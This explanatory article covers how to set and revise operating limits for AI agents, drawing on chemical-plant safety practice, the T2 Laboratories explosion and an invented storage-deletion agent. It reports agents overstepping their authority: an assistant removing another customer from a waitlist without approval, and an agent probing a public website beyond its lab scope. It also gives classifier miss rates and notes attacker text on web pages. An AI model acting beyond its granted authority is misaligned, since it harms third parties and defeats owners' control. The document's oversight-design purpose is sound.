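# How to set and revise operating limits for AI agents from their failures

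## What is an operating limit for an AI agent?

An operating limit for an AI agent is a stated bound on the agent's actions, together with a defined response for when the agent reaches it. For example, a company might cap its purchasing agent's daily spending. When the agent reaches the cap, the payment system refuses the next order and alerts a manager.

Engineers have long set operating limits for machines. Setting them for AI agents is harder because an agent's steps aren't fixed in advance and its models, tools and tasks keep changing.

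### Agents, tool calls and authority

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model, usually a large language model like those behind chatbots, to carry out tasks by taking actions through tools. The software developer Simon Willison prefers to say that an agent "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Anthropic's engineering guide *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents, in which the model chooses the steps, from workflows, in which the model does its part in a sequence that programmers have set. For example, an agent asked to find out why a website is slow may read the logs, query a database, restart a server and read the logs again, without anyone having specified that sequence beforehand.

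Each of those steps is a tool call. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how one works. The model receives a list of tools with their descriptions and produces a structured request that names a tool and fills in the details, such as which file to open. A separate program, the host, executes the request and returns the result, which can influence the model's next request. The model never accesses the database itself. Most operating limits apply between the request and its execution, when the host can still refuse.

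Whether a request succeeds depends on the agent's authority. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines a permission as an authorised operation on a resource, such as reading one folder. A credential is the key or token that lets the agent use its permissions. The paper gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store code. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in a single repository. A narrower token would fit that task, but the user may next ask the assistant to fix broken code, which requires write access.

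Excess authority of this kind is harmless until something leads the agent to use it, such as an attacker's text on a web page or an awkward goal. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that in August 2026 an AI assistant booking gym classes in Australia removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not reverse the change. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) argues that an agent should act only within a standing grant of authority, however well its aims match its owner's, and that designs should not rely on better-trained models to prevent such incidents.

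### An invented case: the storage agent

Suppose a company rents disk space from a cloud provider in volumes, which are virtual disks that employees attach to virtual machines. Employees often forget about a volume once its machine is gone, but the provider keeps charging for it, so the company runs an agent that finds and deletes unused volumes. Some volumes only look unused. One might hold the only copy of some accounts that a program reads once a quarter.

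A wrong deletion is permanent and costs the company up to $5,000. The agent's owner has decided to accept a loss of at most $50,000 a month, which is the loss budget. Ten wrong deletions at $5,000 each would use it up. The total number of deletions the budget allows depends on how often the agent is wrong, which nobody knows on the first day.

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, which brings together companies and researchers, recommends basing how strict an agent's controls are on the stakes of its actions, whether anyone can reverse them, and how much freedom its design gives it. The storage agent has few tools, which is a reason for looser controls, but the report lists deleting data as an example of an irreversible action.

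### Five kinds of limit

The simplest kind of limit forbids an action outright. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which a model called a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user and allows or blocks them. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to send them must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Users can also write their own deny rules, which take effect before the classifier reviews an action, according to Anthropic's documentation.

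A guardrail is a rule, instruction or classifier that applies a limit while the agent runs. A ban written in the agent's prompt is a weak guardrail, because the model may not follow it. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, advises owners to block a banned tool through access controls instead, so that the agent cannot call it. It makes an exception for harms that are hard to define with fixed rules, such as offensive content, where a model-based check may work better.

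A cap on quantity or rate allows an action up to a set amount or frequency. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a gateway, running on a separate machine from the agent, that counts the calls to each tool within a fixed period and denies any call over the cap. Refused calls do not count, so an attacker cannot use up the cap with requests that would be refused anyway. But a cap on each agent does not cap the total across agents. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of fifty purchasing agents, each within its own cap, that see the same price spike and all decide to buy at once.

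Some limits allow an agent to take certain actions only with a person's approval. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of IMDA's case studies, can read files freely but must ask before it edits them, and the approval expires when the session ends.

A limit can also be a threshold on a monitor's score. IMDA describes an agent, built by the Singapore company Cyber Sierra, that fills in security questionnaires. A language model critiques each draft answer, and a set of numerical measures rates qualities such as faithfulness to the source documents. The draft must reach the passing threshold on both checks. A monitor for harmful actions instead blocks any action whose suspicion score is too high.

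The last kind of limit stops the run. Cyber Sierra's agent gets three attempts at an answer before the system terminates it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes software that halts the agent and turns to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is present, the software ends the process. To apply such a stop rule, the software only has to count refusals and doesn't need to judge any single action.

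The storage agent could carry all five at once.

| Kind of limit | The bound | The response |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden action | Any volume with a legal-hold label | The cloud provider's access controls refuse the deletion |
| Cap | A fixed number of deletions a day | The host refuses further deletions until the next day |
| Required approval | Any volume that another department created | The agent waits for that department's answer |
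| Threshold on a score | A monitor's estimate that the volume is still in use | The host blocks the deletion above a set value |
| Stop rule | Several refusals in a row | The run ends and the owner receives the log |

### Safe, unsafe and untested

An agent's operating envelope is the set of conditions and actions that lie inside all of its limits. Andrew Buchanan, a security architect at Lloyds Banking Group, compares an agent's boundaries to the flight envelope, an earlier aviation term for the range of speed, load and altitude within which an aircraft can operate freely. Chemical plants use a similar concept called the operating window, the range of a variable such as temperature within which equipment and reaction stay safe.

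How well an envelope can be set depends on what is known about the situations the system may meet. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022), which discusses systems such as automatic emergency braking, divides these situations into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe. Nobody can tell an unknown safe situation from an unknown unsafe one until it has been tested or analysed, so three groups are enough for setting limits: known safe, known unsafe and untested. For example, deleting a volume is known safe if its owner has confirmed in writing that she no longer needs it. Deleting the volume under a running database is known unsafe. Deleting a volume that no machine has read for ninety days, and whose owner has left the company, is untested.

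A list of banned actions leaves every untested action inside the envelope, while a list of permitted actions keeps untested ones out by refusing anything not listed. *aiAuthZ* by default blocks any tool that the policy does not mention. Rueß and Burton also want the envelope to include only behaviour known to be sufficiently safe, even though this excludes some behaviour that would have been acceptable. They add that the envelope needs continual adaptation. For example, ninety days without a read may be good evidence that data is unused, but not once the finance department starts a job that reads data only once a year.

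### False blocks and misses

A limit can stop a harmless action, which is a false block, or let through a harmful one, which is a miss. Keeping untested behaviour outside the envelope causes false blocks when that behaviour is safe, while allowing it causes misses when it is harmful.

Anthropic measured both errors for an early version of auto mode. Its classifier works in two stages: a quick, strict filter, then a slower check of whatever the filter flagged. On 10,000 actions from employees' real sessions, the filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the slower check cut this to 0.4%, or from roughly 850 needless blocks to 40. But it also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. Because that sample is small, the full system's true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic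 examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. It could make the same mistake with an instruction such as "Delete the unused volumes".

People who approve actions by hand also make both errors. In a later experiment, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with a coding agent and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the product, and the testers may have been careless because they were not working on their own code. Still, the gap is too wide to assume that human approval catches every dangerous action.

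For the storage agent, a false block means paying rent on an idle disk for a while longer, while a miss costs up to $5,000 that can't be recovered. This difference is a reason to make the limit strict, but only up to a point, because people find ways around controls that interrupt them too often. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks switched off.

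### Two ways to set a limit

Trial-and-error limit setting means choosing an initial limit, then tightening it after failures and loosening it after successes. Buchanan, for example, asked an agent to survey the weak points of a practice website installed on his home network, but the agent probed the public copy of the site on the internet. He then restricted the agent to addresses inside his lab. In May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five partner agencies recommended a more careful version, in which organisations widen an agent's access and autonomy in phases and use continuous evaluation to decide when to expand them and when to roll them back after failures.

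Learning limits from an agent's failures is appealing because the owner needs no theory of how the agent goes wrong, and work can begin at once. The evidence comes from the real system doing real work, and it includes failures that nobody would have thought to list. The dispute over whether it is acceptable to learn a limit by letting harm happen is older than AI.

Principled derivation means working the limit out from a model of how harm arises. *The Irreversibility Budget* gives an example in which the owner sets a maximum loss. For each action, the software estimates the loss that would remain after any attempt at recovery and adds it to a running total. If the next action would push the total past the maximum, the software denies it or passes it to a person. Derivation can also start from the structure of the whole system. For this, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners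 recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards that arise from the way components interact, even when no single part is faulty.

With this approach, nobody has to lose data to find out where the limit belongs. The reasoning is also on record, so when an assumption changes, the owner can see which limits depended on it.

Most real deployments mix the two. Dayos, a software company in IMDA's case studies, scored every type of internal IT request before launch for severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it. Its agent now handles about 60% of requests alone, including password resets. For another 30%, it proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. It does not handle the remaining 10%. Dayos derived these limits, if roughly, but it also audits the automated requests every two weeks and plans to reconsider some of the forbidden ones as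 it sees safeguards work in use.

The storage agent's owner faces the same choice with less room for mistakes. If she guesses a limit and then adjusts it, she may lose $5,000 each time she finds it was too loose, and she can afford ten such losses in a month. If she calculates the limit first, she avoids those losses, but she needs to know how often the agent deletes the wrong volume. Before the agent has run, she has to get that figure from somewhere else.

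## How do chemical plants set their operating windows?

Before running a reactor, chemical engineers use laboratory measurements to work out the temperature at which it would explode, then set alarms and automatic shutdowns below that limit. US law requires companies to write down such limits for the most hazardous processes. Plants also learn from experience, but a long run of successful batches can reveal little about a hazard that nobody has tested for, as an explosion in Florida showed in 2007.

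### Limits inside limits

A plant usually sets several limits on the same variable, with a different response when each is crossed. Chemical Processing's *Process Safety Management Audits Find Confusion Common*, an article by two safety consultants, gives the example of a process that normally runs between 100 and 120°C. Safety, product quality and ease of operation all help determine this range. If the temperature leaves the range, the operators or the control system try to bring it back. The safe limit, also called the design limit, is further out, and beyond it the equipment may fail and people may get hurt.

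The table fills in the levels for such a reactor. Only the target range comes from the article, and the other temperatures are invented.

| Level | Temperature | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Target range | 100–120°C | None |
| Alarm | 125°C | An operator finds the cause and corrects it |
| Trip | 140°C | An automatic system stops the heating and the feed |
| Safe limit | 150°C | None that the plant can rely on |

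Some processes have a buffer above the safe limit before the worst can happen, but according to the consultants many have none.

The gaps between levels must leave enough time to act, and a runaway reaction speeds up as it gets hotter. ESCIS's *Thermal Process Safety* (1993), a handbook from the Swiss chemical industry's expert commission on safety, gives the rule of thumb that a reaction's rate doubles or triples with every 10°C rise. If an uncooled mixture takes an hour to heat from 120 to 130°C, it takes 20 to 30 minutes to reach 140°C and only 7 to 15 minutes more to reach 150°C. An operator who responds to the alarm in the table therefore has far more time than one who waits for the trip.

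Operating windows also have lower limits. If a reactor is too cold, ingredients accumulate without reacting. When the mixture warms up, they can all react at once and give off heat faster than the cooling system can remove it.

### What US law requires

The main US rule on such hazards is 29 CFR 1910.119, *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces. It applies to processes that involve listed chemicals above a threshold quantity, or at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one place. The current text is in the online Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR).

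The rule requires an employer to compile written information about a process before analysing its hazards. This information must include safe upper and lower limits for variables such as temperature, pressure, flow and composition, and an evaluation of what would happen if the process went outside them, including the effects on employees' safety and health. It must also include data on the chemicals' reactivity and thermal stability, the kind of data an engineer can use to derive a temperature limit. The rule does not set the limits itself or prescribe a method for calculating them.

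Employers must also write operating procedures that state the operating limits, the consequences of going outside them and the steps to correct or avoid a deviation. Chemical Processing's consultants interpret these operating limits as a second set, closer to normal operation than the safe limits. The rule doesn't explicitly require a list of corrective steps for the safe limits, but OSHA's guidance treats emergency shutdown as the final step.

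The employer must finish the hazard analysis for a new plant and deal with its recommendations before bringing in any highly hazardous chemicals. It therefore can't wait for accidents to find its operating limits, although the rule doesn't stop it from writing down a poor estimate.

Many companies still document their operating limits incorrectly. They must audit their compliance every three years, and the oldest plants had completed seven to nine audits when the consultants wrote. Yet auditors found sites with a single list of limits that didn't show which kind each one was. Other sites had copied the alarm settings from the control system, many of which were there to protect product quality. Some listed only the opening of a relief valve as the consequence of high pressure, which gives operators little reason to hurry, although the worst case was a burst vessel and a toxic release.

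The consultants recommend checking the list of limits against the hazard analysis. For example, if high flow appears in the analysis as a possible cause of a leak, the list should include a limit on flow.

### Windows for slow damage

Heat can destroy a reactor in minutes, but corrosion may take years to eat through a pipe. To control slow damage, refineries and chemical plants use integrity operating windows, which are limits on the variables that affect how fast equipment wears out. The standard guidance is Recommended Practice 584, *Integrity Operating Windows* (second edition, 2021), from the American Petroleum Institute (API), an industry association.

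Davis's *Implementing an ‘Integrity Operating Window’ Program* describes the work process, based on the first edition. A team of engineers first lists every way each piece of equipment could deteriorate, given its material and what flows through it. For a furnace tube, one damage mechanism is gradual weakening from overheating. The team then chooses a variable that reveals the mechanism and that operators can control, such as the tube's surface temperature, and sets a limit on it. Because the damage takes time, the limit usually includes a duration as well as a value.

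Next, the team ranks each limit by how likely the failure is and how bad it would be. The ranking determines the response:

- A critical limit covers high-risk damage that could happen quickly. For example, a very acidic stream could soon cause a leak, so an alarm sounds and an operator must act immediately.
- A standard limit covers medium-risk damage that takes longer, such as the overheated furnace tube. Operators and a reliability specialist receive an alert and have a set time to respond.
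- An informational limit covers low-risk changes. Operators usually do nothing, but a specialist may use the reading to change how often inspectors check the equipment.

The team documents each limit and the response to exceeding it, trains the staff, and connects the limits to the plant's monitoring and maintenance systems. It later reviews whether each limit works and whether it causes needless alarms. Reviews matter because the original assumptions can stop being true. For instance, crude oil with a different sulphur content can damage parts of a refinery that the engineers did not expect it to affect.

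Plants can learn from an excursion as well as correct it. *Managing an IOW Implementation Program from Development to Sustainment* (Hall, 2024) divides a variable's range into green, yellow and orange zones. In the yellow zone, equipment may wear out early, so specialists watch it closely, but immediate action may not be needed. In the orange zone, operators must return to normal conditions immediately. An engineer should then assess whether the equipment is still fit for service, because restoring normal conditions doesn't reveal damage that has already occurred.

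In Hall's experience as an engineer, companies often define their operating windows but never set up a full programme to manage them, or let the programme lapse. He gives no figures for this. According to an article in the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' magazine, companies also have little guidance on how to run a programme once they have chosen the limits.

### Calculating a limit from reaction heat

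For a runaway reaction, engineers can often calculate where the danger begins. Many industrial reactions give off heat, which a cooling system removes. If the cooling fails, the ingredients that have not yet reacted keep reacting and heat the mixture. ESCIS gives the resulting temperature rise, from which the highest temperature follows:

**highest temperature = process temperature + unreacted fraction × adiabatic temperature rise**

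The adiabatic temperature rise is how much the mixture would warm if the whole reaction took place and no heat escaped. It equals the heat that a kilogram of the mixture releases, divided by the heat needed to warm that kilogram by one degree. For example, if a kilogram releases 240 kilojoules and needs 2 kilojoules to warm by one degree, the mixture would warm by 120 kelvin (K), which is the same rise as 120 degrees Celsius.

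Suppose this mixture reacts at 80°C and the cooling fails when 30% of it is still unreacted. The highest temperature is then 80 + 0.30 × 120 = 116°C. If the product begins to decompose dangerously at 130°C, the reactor stays at least 14 degrees below that point.

The same formula gives the limit on the unreacted fraction. The mixture can warm by 50 degrees before it reaches 130°C, and 50 divided by 120 is 0.417, so the fraction must stay below about 42%. If the cooling failed with all the ingredients in the reactor and none yet reacted, the temperature would rise toward 200°C.

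A reactor's temperature does not show how much of the feed is still unreacted. ESCIS describes a plant that made a polymer by feeding acrylic acid and a catalyst into a reactor at 100–105°C. Because of a faulty pump or a blocked inlet, 80% of the acid mixture had gone in but only 10% of the catalyst. A little more catalyst then made the accumulated acid react. The temperature shot up to 130°C and the mixture burst out through the vessel's seals, even though the safety valves had opened. A limit on the ratio of the two feeds could have stopped the process earlier than any temperature limit.

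Plants can keep the unreacted fraction low by adding one ingredient slowly enough that it reacts almost as fast as it enters. If the cooling fails, they stop the feed. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Glossary* defines the highest temperature on the assumption that the feed stops immediately, so a plant that relies on the calculation also needs a dependable way to stop the feed.

Engineers find the unreacted fraction by running the process in a reaction calorimeter, a one- or two-litre vessel that copies the plant's stirring, feed and temperature and measures the heat released over time. They compare the heat released so far with the amount of ingredient added to work out how much has not yet reacted. A cooling failure is most dangerous when this unreacted amount is at its peak.

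The engineers can use these measurements to set a maximum feed rate and a minimum temperature. Running the example at 70°C instead of 80°C would raise the permitted unreacted fraction from 42% to 50%. It would also slow the reaction to a half or a third of its speed at 80°C, so more of the ingredient would accumulate at the same feed rate.

The temperature at which decomposition becomes dangerous has to be measured separately. Sheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Thermal Risk Evaluation of the Fluorobenzotriazolone Nitration Process*, studied a step in making a weedkiller. They estimated that the mixture, if left uncooled at 95.7°C, would take 24 hours to reach its fastest rate of decomposition, and they used that temperature as their threshold. The process reached 27.5°C in normal operation, and a cooling failure could raise that by 81.86 K to 109.36°C. Because this was above the threshold,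 and the mixture would not boil before decomposing, they put the process in the most hazardous of five classes.

Their calculation uses the full temperature rise, which assumes that nothing had reacted when the cooling failed. By the formula above, the mixture would stay below the threshold as long as less than about 83% of it was unreacted. The next step, in which the mixture is added to water, has a much smaller margin. It runs at 30°C, with a threshold of 37.9°C and a full temperature rise of about 197 K, so no more than about 4% of the heat can remain unreleased. Sheng and colleagues put this step in the worst class too, but they found that little heat accumulated and considered a runaway unlikely if the mixture was added slowly, so the step's safety depends on the feed rate.

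These calculations can be wrong if the laboratory measurements don't reflect conditions in the plant. In another of ESCIS's cases, workers had to leave 2,600 kilograms of a melted chemical in a heated reactor over a weekend. They knew from laboratory tests that about 1% of it would decompose each day at 90°C, and they accepted the loss. On Sunday evening the reactor burst. The laboratory had held its sample at a constant temperature, but in the large unstirred mass the heat from the slow decomposition could hardly escape. ESCIS therefore warns against applying a safety margin that worked in one situation to another.

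Temperature may also be the wrong variable to watch. *Review on hazard classification methodology*, a student project by Prach and Zhao at Purdue University, points out that a gas-producing reaction can reach a dangerous pressure before the liquid boils.

### The T2 Laboratories explosion

T2 Laboratories, a company with 12 employees in Jacksonville, Florida, made a petrol additive in a 9,300-litre reactor. On 19 December 2007, its 175th batch exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds (640 kilograms) of TNT. The explosion killed four employees, including one of the two owners, and injured 32 people, most of them at neighbouring businesses. The fullest account is the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

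T2 had laboratory experience as well as 174 earlier production batches. Before the company built the plant, its other owner, a chemist, made about 110 test batches in a one-litre glass reactor. None went above 193°C, and he never saw extreme heating. The small reactor sometimes needed heating but never cooling. A large reactor has much less surface for its volume and retains more of its heat, so these tests were a poor guide to how much cooling the plant would need.

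The first production batch, in January 2004, heated up unexpectedly. T2 added cooling to that step and changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches. The fifth batch ran out of control and the tenth also became hotter than expected, but T2 did not halt production to find the cause. After the eleventh batch, it told investors that the plant had started up successfully. From the 42nd batch on, it increased the batch size by a third, with no record of a new hazard analysis. T2 was setting its limits by trial and error, and for more than three years after those early batches this appeared to have worked.

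An operator reported a cooling problem ten minutes before the reactor burst. The CSB could not establish which part had failed, but it concluded that insufficient cooling was the only credible cause. The cooling system depended on a single supply of city water, with no backup immediately available, and T2 generally repaired components only after they broke.

The CSB had T2's recipe tested in calorimeters that retain heat much as a large reactor does, to find out why losing the cooling was so destructive. At about 177°C, the sodium reacted with another ingredient and gave off heat, as T2 intended. Above 199°C, a second, more violent reaction began between the sodium and the solvent. The temperature rose by as much as 1,300°C a minute, and the test vessels burst.

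T2 had never tested for this second reaction, and the CSB thought the owners probably did not know about it. They ran the process only 22 degrees below the temperature at which the reaction started. A 1960 patent had suggested that sodium and this solvent could react slightly above T2's normal temperature.

T2 could have used calorimetry to find out how small its margin was before it built the plant. All the ingredients for the first step were in the reactor before heating began, so there was no feed to stop if the cooling failed. ESCIS gives 50 K as the adiabatic temperature rise of a typical reaction. Even with a rise that small, losing the cooling at 177°C would have taken the mixture past 199°C if more than about 44% of it had not yet reacted.

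The measurements would also have changed the setting of T2's rupture disk, a thin plate that bursts to release pressure before the vessel does. T2 sized the disk for the gas produced in normal operation, and it was set to burst at 400 pounds per square inch. The CSB calculated that a relief device of any size with that setting was unlikely to save the reactor once the second reaction had begun. At a setting of 75, the disk would probably have burst during the first reaction. The liquid could then have boiled off, taking heat and unreacted ingredients with it.

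T2 could not have learned any of this from its successful batches, because the cooling had presumably always kept the mixture below 199°C. Another hundred successful batches would have made T2 more confident without showing what happened when the cooling failed.

Still, three of T2's first ten batches had overheated, and the company could have investigated these near misses. A consultant had also identified the need for a hazard and operability study, in which a team asks what would happen if each variable went too high or too low, but the CSB found no evidence that T2 ever did one. A thorough study would probably have led the company to run the missing tests.

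The rule on safe limits did not cover the first step of T2's process, because OSHA tested a mixture of the chemicals from that step and found that it did not meet the definition of a flammable liquid. An earlier CSB study of 167 serious accidents with reactive chemicals found that more than half also involved chemicals outside the main federal safety rules.

Even when a plant analyzes a process, the analysis protects only against hazards that someone thought to include. Morton International, a dye manufacturer in New Jersey, assessed one of its processes in 1990 and again in 1995. Neither assessment considered a runaway reaction, and in 1998 a runaway caused an explosion that injured nine employees.

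### Where plants do learn from experience

Some accidents are too unusual to predict. In one of ESCIS's cases, a plant had fitted a reactor with an extra cooling coil and a stirrer that sat higher than the standard one, then removed the coil. Six months later, somebody accidentally moved the stirrer to its highest position, where it no longer reached the liquid at the start of a batch, so the ingredients settled in layers. The thermometer was in the cold bottom layer, so the control system turned the heating fully on. When the rising liquid finally reached the stirrer, the layers mixed and reacted. ESCIS says that a risk analysis could hardly have anticipated this sequence, but that a physical cap on the heating temperature would at least have stopped the heating from making the accident worse.

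US law requires plants to use their operating history as well as their initial hazard analysis. The hazard analysis must identify earlier incidents that could have been catastrophic, and a team must update it at least every five years. Employers must investigate near misses as well as releases, and must inspect equipment more often if operating experience shows the need. Before changing the process or its procedures, they must consider the technical basis for the change and its effect on safety, a requirement called management of change.

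Experience is most useful for slow damage. If a pipe corrodes faster than engineers expected, inspectors can measure the loss of metal and the plant can tighten the limit before anything leaks. A wrong estimate then shortens the pipe's life. At T2, no comparable measurement was possible during normal batches, and the explosion was the first clear evidence of the second reaction.

Trial and error is also useful within limits that engineers have already calculated. Chemists often search for the temperature and concentration that give the best yield, sometimes with an algorithm that picks the next experiment. *A Brief Introduction to Chemical Reaction Optimization* warns that such algorithms may suggest unsafe conditions and recommends measuring a reaction's heat in the laboratory before scaling it up. Chemists can then concentrate on yield because the dangerous conditions are already excluded.

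But experience can also push a plant in the wrong direction. *Pushing Process Limits Without Compromising Safety* describes capacity "creep", in which small improvements raise a plant's output until it runs close to or beyond its original design limits. People may also get used to excursions that do no harm. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS, 2015) describes two incidents at very different plants where the process had exceeded its safe limits beforehand and staff had come to accept this as normal. An excursion without an accident may mean that the limit is too strict or, equally, that nothing else happened to go wrong that day. The plant has to review why the limit was set to tell which explanation is right.

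### What doesn't carry over to AI agents

The heat calculation works because energy is conserved. A reactor can't release more heat than its ingredients contain, so an engineer can work out the worst case without predicting which valve or pump will fail. An agent's actions have no natural limit on the damage they can do. The same short command might delete one unused volume or every volume the agent's credentials can reach. The storage agent's owner can set a limit by capping the number of deletions, but unlike conservation of energy, her cap holds only while the software enforces it correctly.

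Chemical plants also have the advantage of continuous variables. A reactor heating from 120 to 150°C must pass through 125°C, where an alarm can sound, whereas an agent can go from reading a list of storage volumes to deleting the wrong one in a single step. And if a mixture is stable in the same vessel at 115°C and at 117°C, an engineer can be fairly confident that it is stable at 116°C. But two storage volumes with almost identical names and ages may hold an abandoned test and a company's only copy of its accounts, so safely deleting the first is weak evidence that deleting the second is safe.

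Some of an agent's behaviour can be measured in numbers, such as deletions per hour or money spent, and an owner can set nested limits on those. But these numbers measure how much the agent does, so deleting an empty volume adds as much to the count as deleting one that held the accounts.

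## How can an agent's limits be worked out before anything has failed?

An agent's owner can derive many of its limits before the first run by working backwards from the losses she can't accept. She lists those losses and traces which of the agent's actions could cause them. Then she removes any authority the task doesn't need, makes the remaining actions reversible where she can, and caps the risk that is left. The storage agent's owner can do all this without knowing the agent's failure rate. But she has to foresee how harm could arise, and agents have gone wrong in ways that experienced engineers did not foresee.

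### Tracing losses back to actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which MIT researchers developed for complex machinery and software, is a procedure for the first two steps. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes it as a chain from losses to hazards, to unsafe control actions, and then to the constraints that prevent them.

For the storage agent, one loss is the destruction of the only copy of some accounts. The matching hazard, a system state that could lead to that loss, is that the volume holding those accounts is due to be deleted. The analyst then draws the control structure, which shows who commands what and what information comes back. The owner instructs the agent, the agent sends commands to the cloud provider, and the provider returns a list of volumes and the date each was last read.

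In STPA, the analyst checks every command for four ways it can be unsafe. The examples in the table are invented.

| How the command is unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Someone gives it when it does harm | The agent deletes the only copy of the accounts | The host requires a second copy or the data owner's confirmation |
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The agent doesn't cancel a deletion after an objection | An objection cancels the deletion automatically |
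| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent deletes a volume before its backup has finished | The host waits until it has verified the backup |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | A batch of deletions continues after the list of volumes in use is out of date | The host refuses deletions based on an old list |

In the third row, the backup and the deletion both work as designed, and the harm comes from their order.

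*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves calendar conflicts and can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, which involves no attacker, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the appointment in its email to colleagues.

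They began by listing the people affected and what each of them values, then treated harm to those values as losses. The user values privacy and the other attendees value timely notice, so a leak and a late message are both losses. To prevent leaks, they required that notification emails contain only essential details. Software can't check whether a detail is essential, so they restated the requirement as a rule about data: an event's details must be kept private from anyone not attending it, and no email may contain data that must be kept private from its recipient. Depending on the stakes, the software can block a flow of data, require it, allow it without asking, or ask the user.

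Doshi and colleagues tested the rules in Alloy, a program that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. Without the rules, Alloy quickly found sequences that leaked private data. With the rules, it found none, and the agent could still move a meeting and notify the attendees. But the test used a formal model, not a working agent, and every piece of data in the model was labeled as private or not. In practice, someone has to supply those labels, and the researchers propose that toolmakers do it.

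Companies may also use a language model to draft the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to such a tool and finds hazards in the tool itself, such as emailing a report that contains unresolved errors.

### Removing authority and adding a way back

The most reliable way to enforce a constraint is to withhold the permissions the agent would need to break it. The storage agent needs to list volumes, see when programs last read them, and label the ones it considers unused, but it doesn't need permission to delete anything. A simple scheduled program, which the agent can't alter, can delete the labelled volumes after a waiting period.

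This division also makes the agent's own action reversible, because anyone can remove a label. During the waiting period, the scheduled program makes the volume unreadable but keeps its contents. A job that still needs the data will fail visibly, and its owner can ask for the volume back.

The delay only helps if it is long enough for someone to notice the mistake. A job that reads the accounts once a quarter may not run for 92 days, so the mistake could go unnoticed through a 30-day delay but would show up during a 100-day one. Neither delay would protect data that a program reads once a year. The company must also keep paying for the volume during the delay, unless it moves the contents to cheaper storage.

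### What the loss budget allows

Some risk remains after these steps, and the owner can cap it with a single division. Without a delay, her monthly loss budget allows:

**most unchecked deletions = loss budget ÷ largest loss per deletion = $50,000 ÷ $5,000 = 10**

A deletion is unchecked until someone establishes whether it was harmless. The cap holds at any failure rate because it assumes every unchecked deletion is wrong. Like the reaction-heat calculation for a chemical reactor, it gives the worst case without predicting what will fail.

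If someone confirms that one of the ten deletions was harmless, the agent may make another. If the deletion was a mistake, the $5,000 loss counts against that month's limit, so after two confirmed losses the agent may have at most eight unchecked deletions at a time. Unchecked deletions also count toward the next month's limit, since their losses may not be discovered until then.

This limit is severe when deletion is permanent. It could take a full quarter to learn whether anybody needed a volume, so the agent could delete only about three a month unless a person checked the volumes first.

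During the 100-day delay, a mistaken deletion can still be undone, so it leads only to a failed job and an engineer's time to restore the volume. If that costs $250, the $50,000 budget covers 200 volumes in the delay at once, or about 60 new ones a month. If nobody asks for a volume during the 100 days, that counts as a check on the deletion, provided anyone who needs its contents would need them at least once a quarter. Volumes that might hold data used only once a year still count at $5,000 each once their deletion is final. Five of them would use half the budget and leave room for only 100 volumes in the delay.

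The calculation holds only if $5,000 is the largest possible loss from deleting a volume, not the average. If one volume held data worth $60,000, deleting it alone would exceed the budget. The owner should therefore not give the agent access to any volume whose value she can't put an upper limit on.

The worst-case cap is also very strict for a reliable agent. If one deletion in a hundred were wrong, ten permanent deletions would cost $500 on average, or 1% of the budget. But the owner needs evidence of the failure rate before she can allow more deletions.

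### Provable limits and adjustable ones

In driving, engineers have gone further and proved that a limit prevents a certain kind of accident. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They considered it hopeless to establish safety by counting test miles, because a company would have to drive a car about thirty billion miles to show that it causes no more than one death per billion hours, then start again after any change to the car's planning software.

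RSS instead derives the distance a car must keep from the car in front, assuming that the front car may brake as hard as it can at any moment:

**safe distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² ÷ 2b − u² ÷ 2B**

Here v is the rear car's speed, u is the front car's speed and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a before it responds, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car brakes at a rate of at most B. Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is one second, and a, b and B are 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared. The safe distance is then 20 + 1 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres. Within that limit, the rear car can use any driving software, including software that nobody fully understands.

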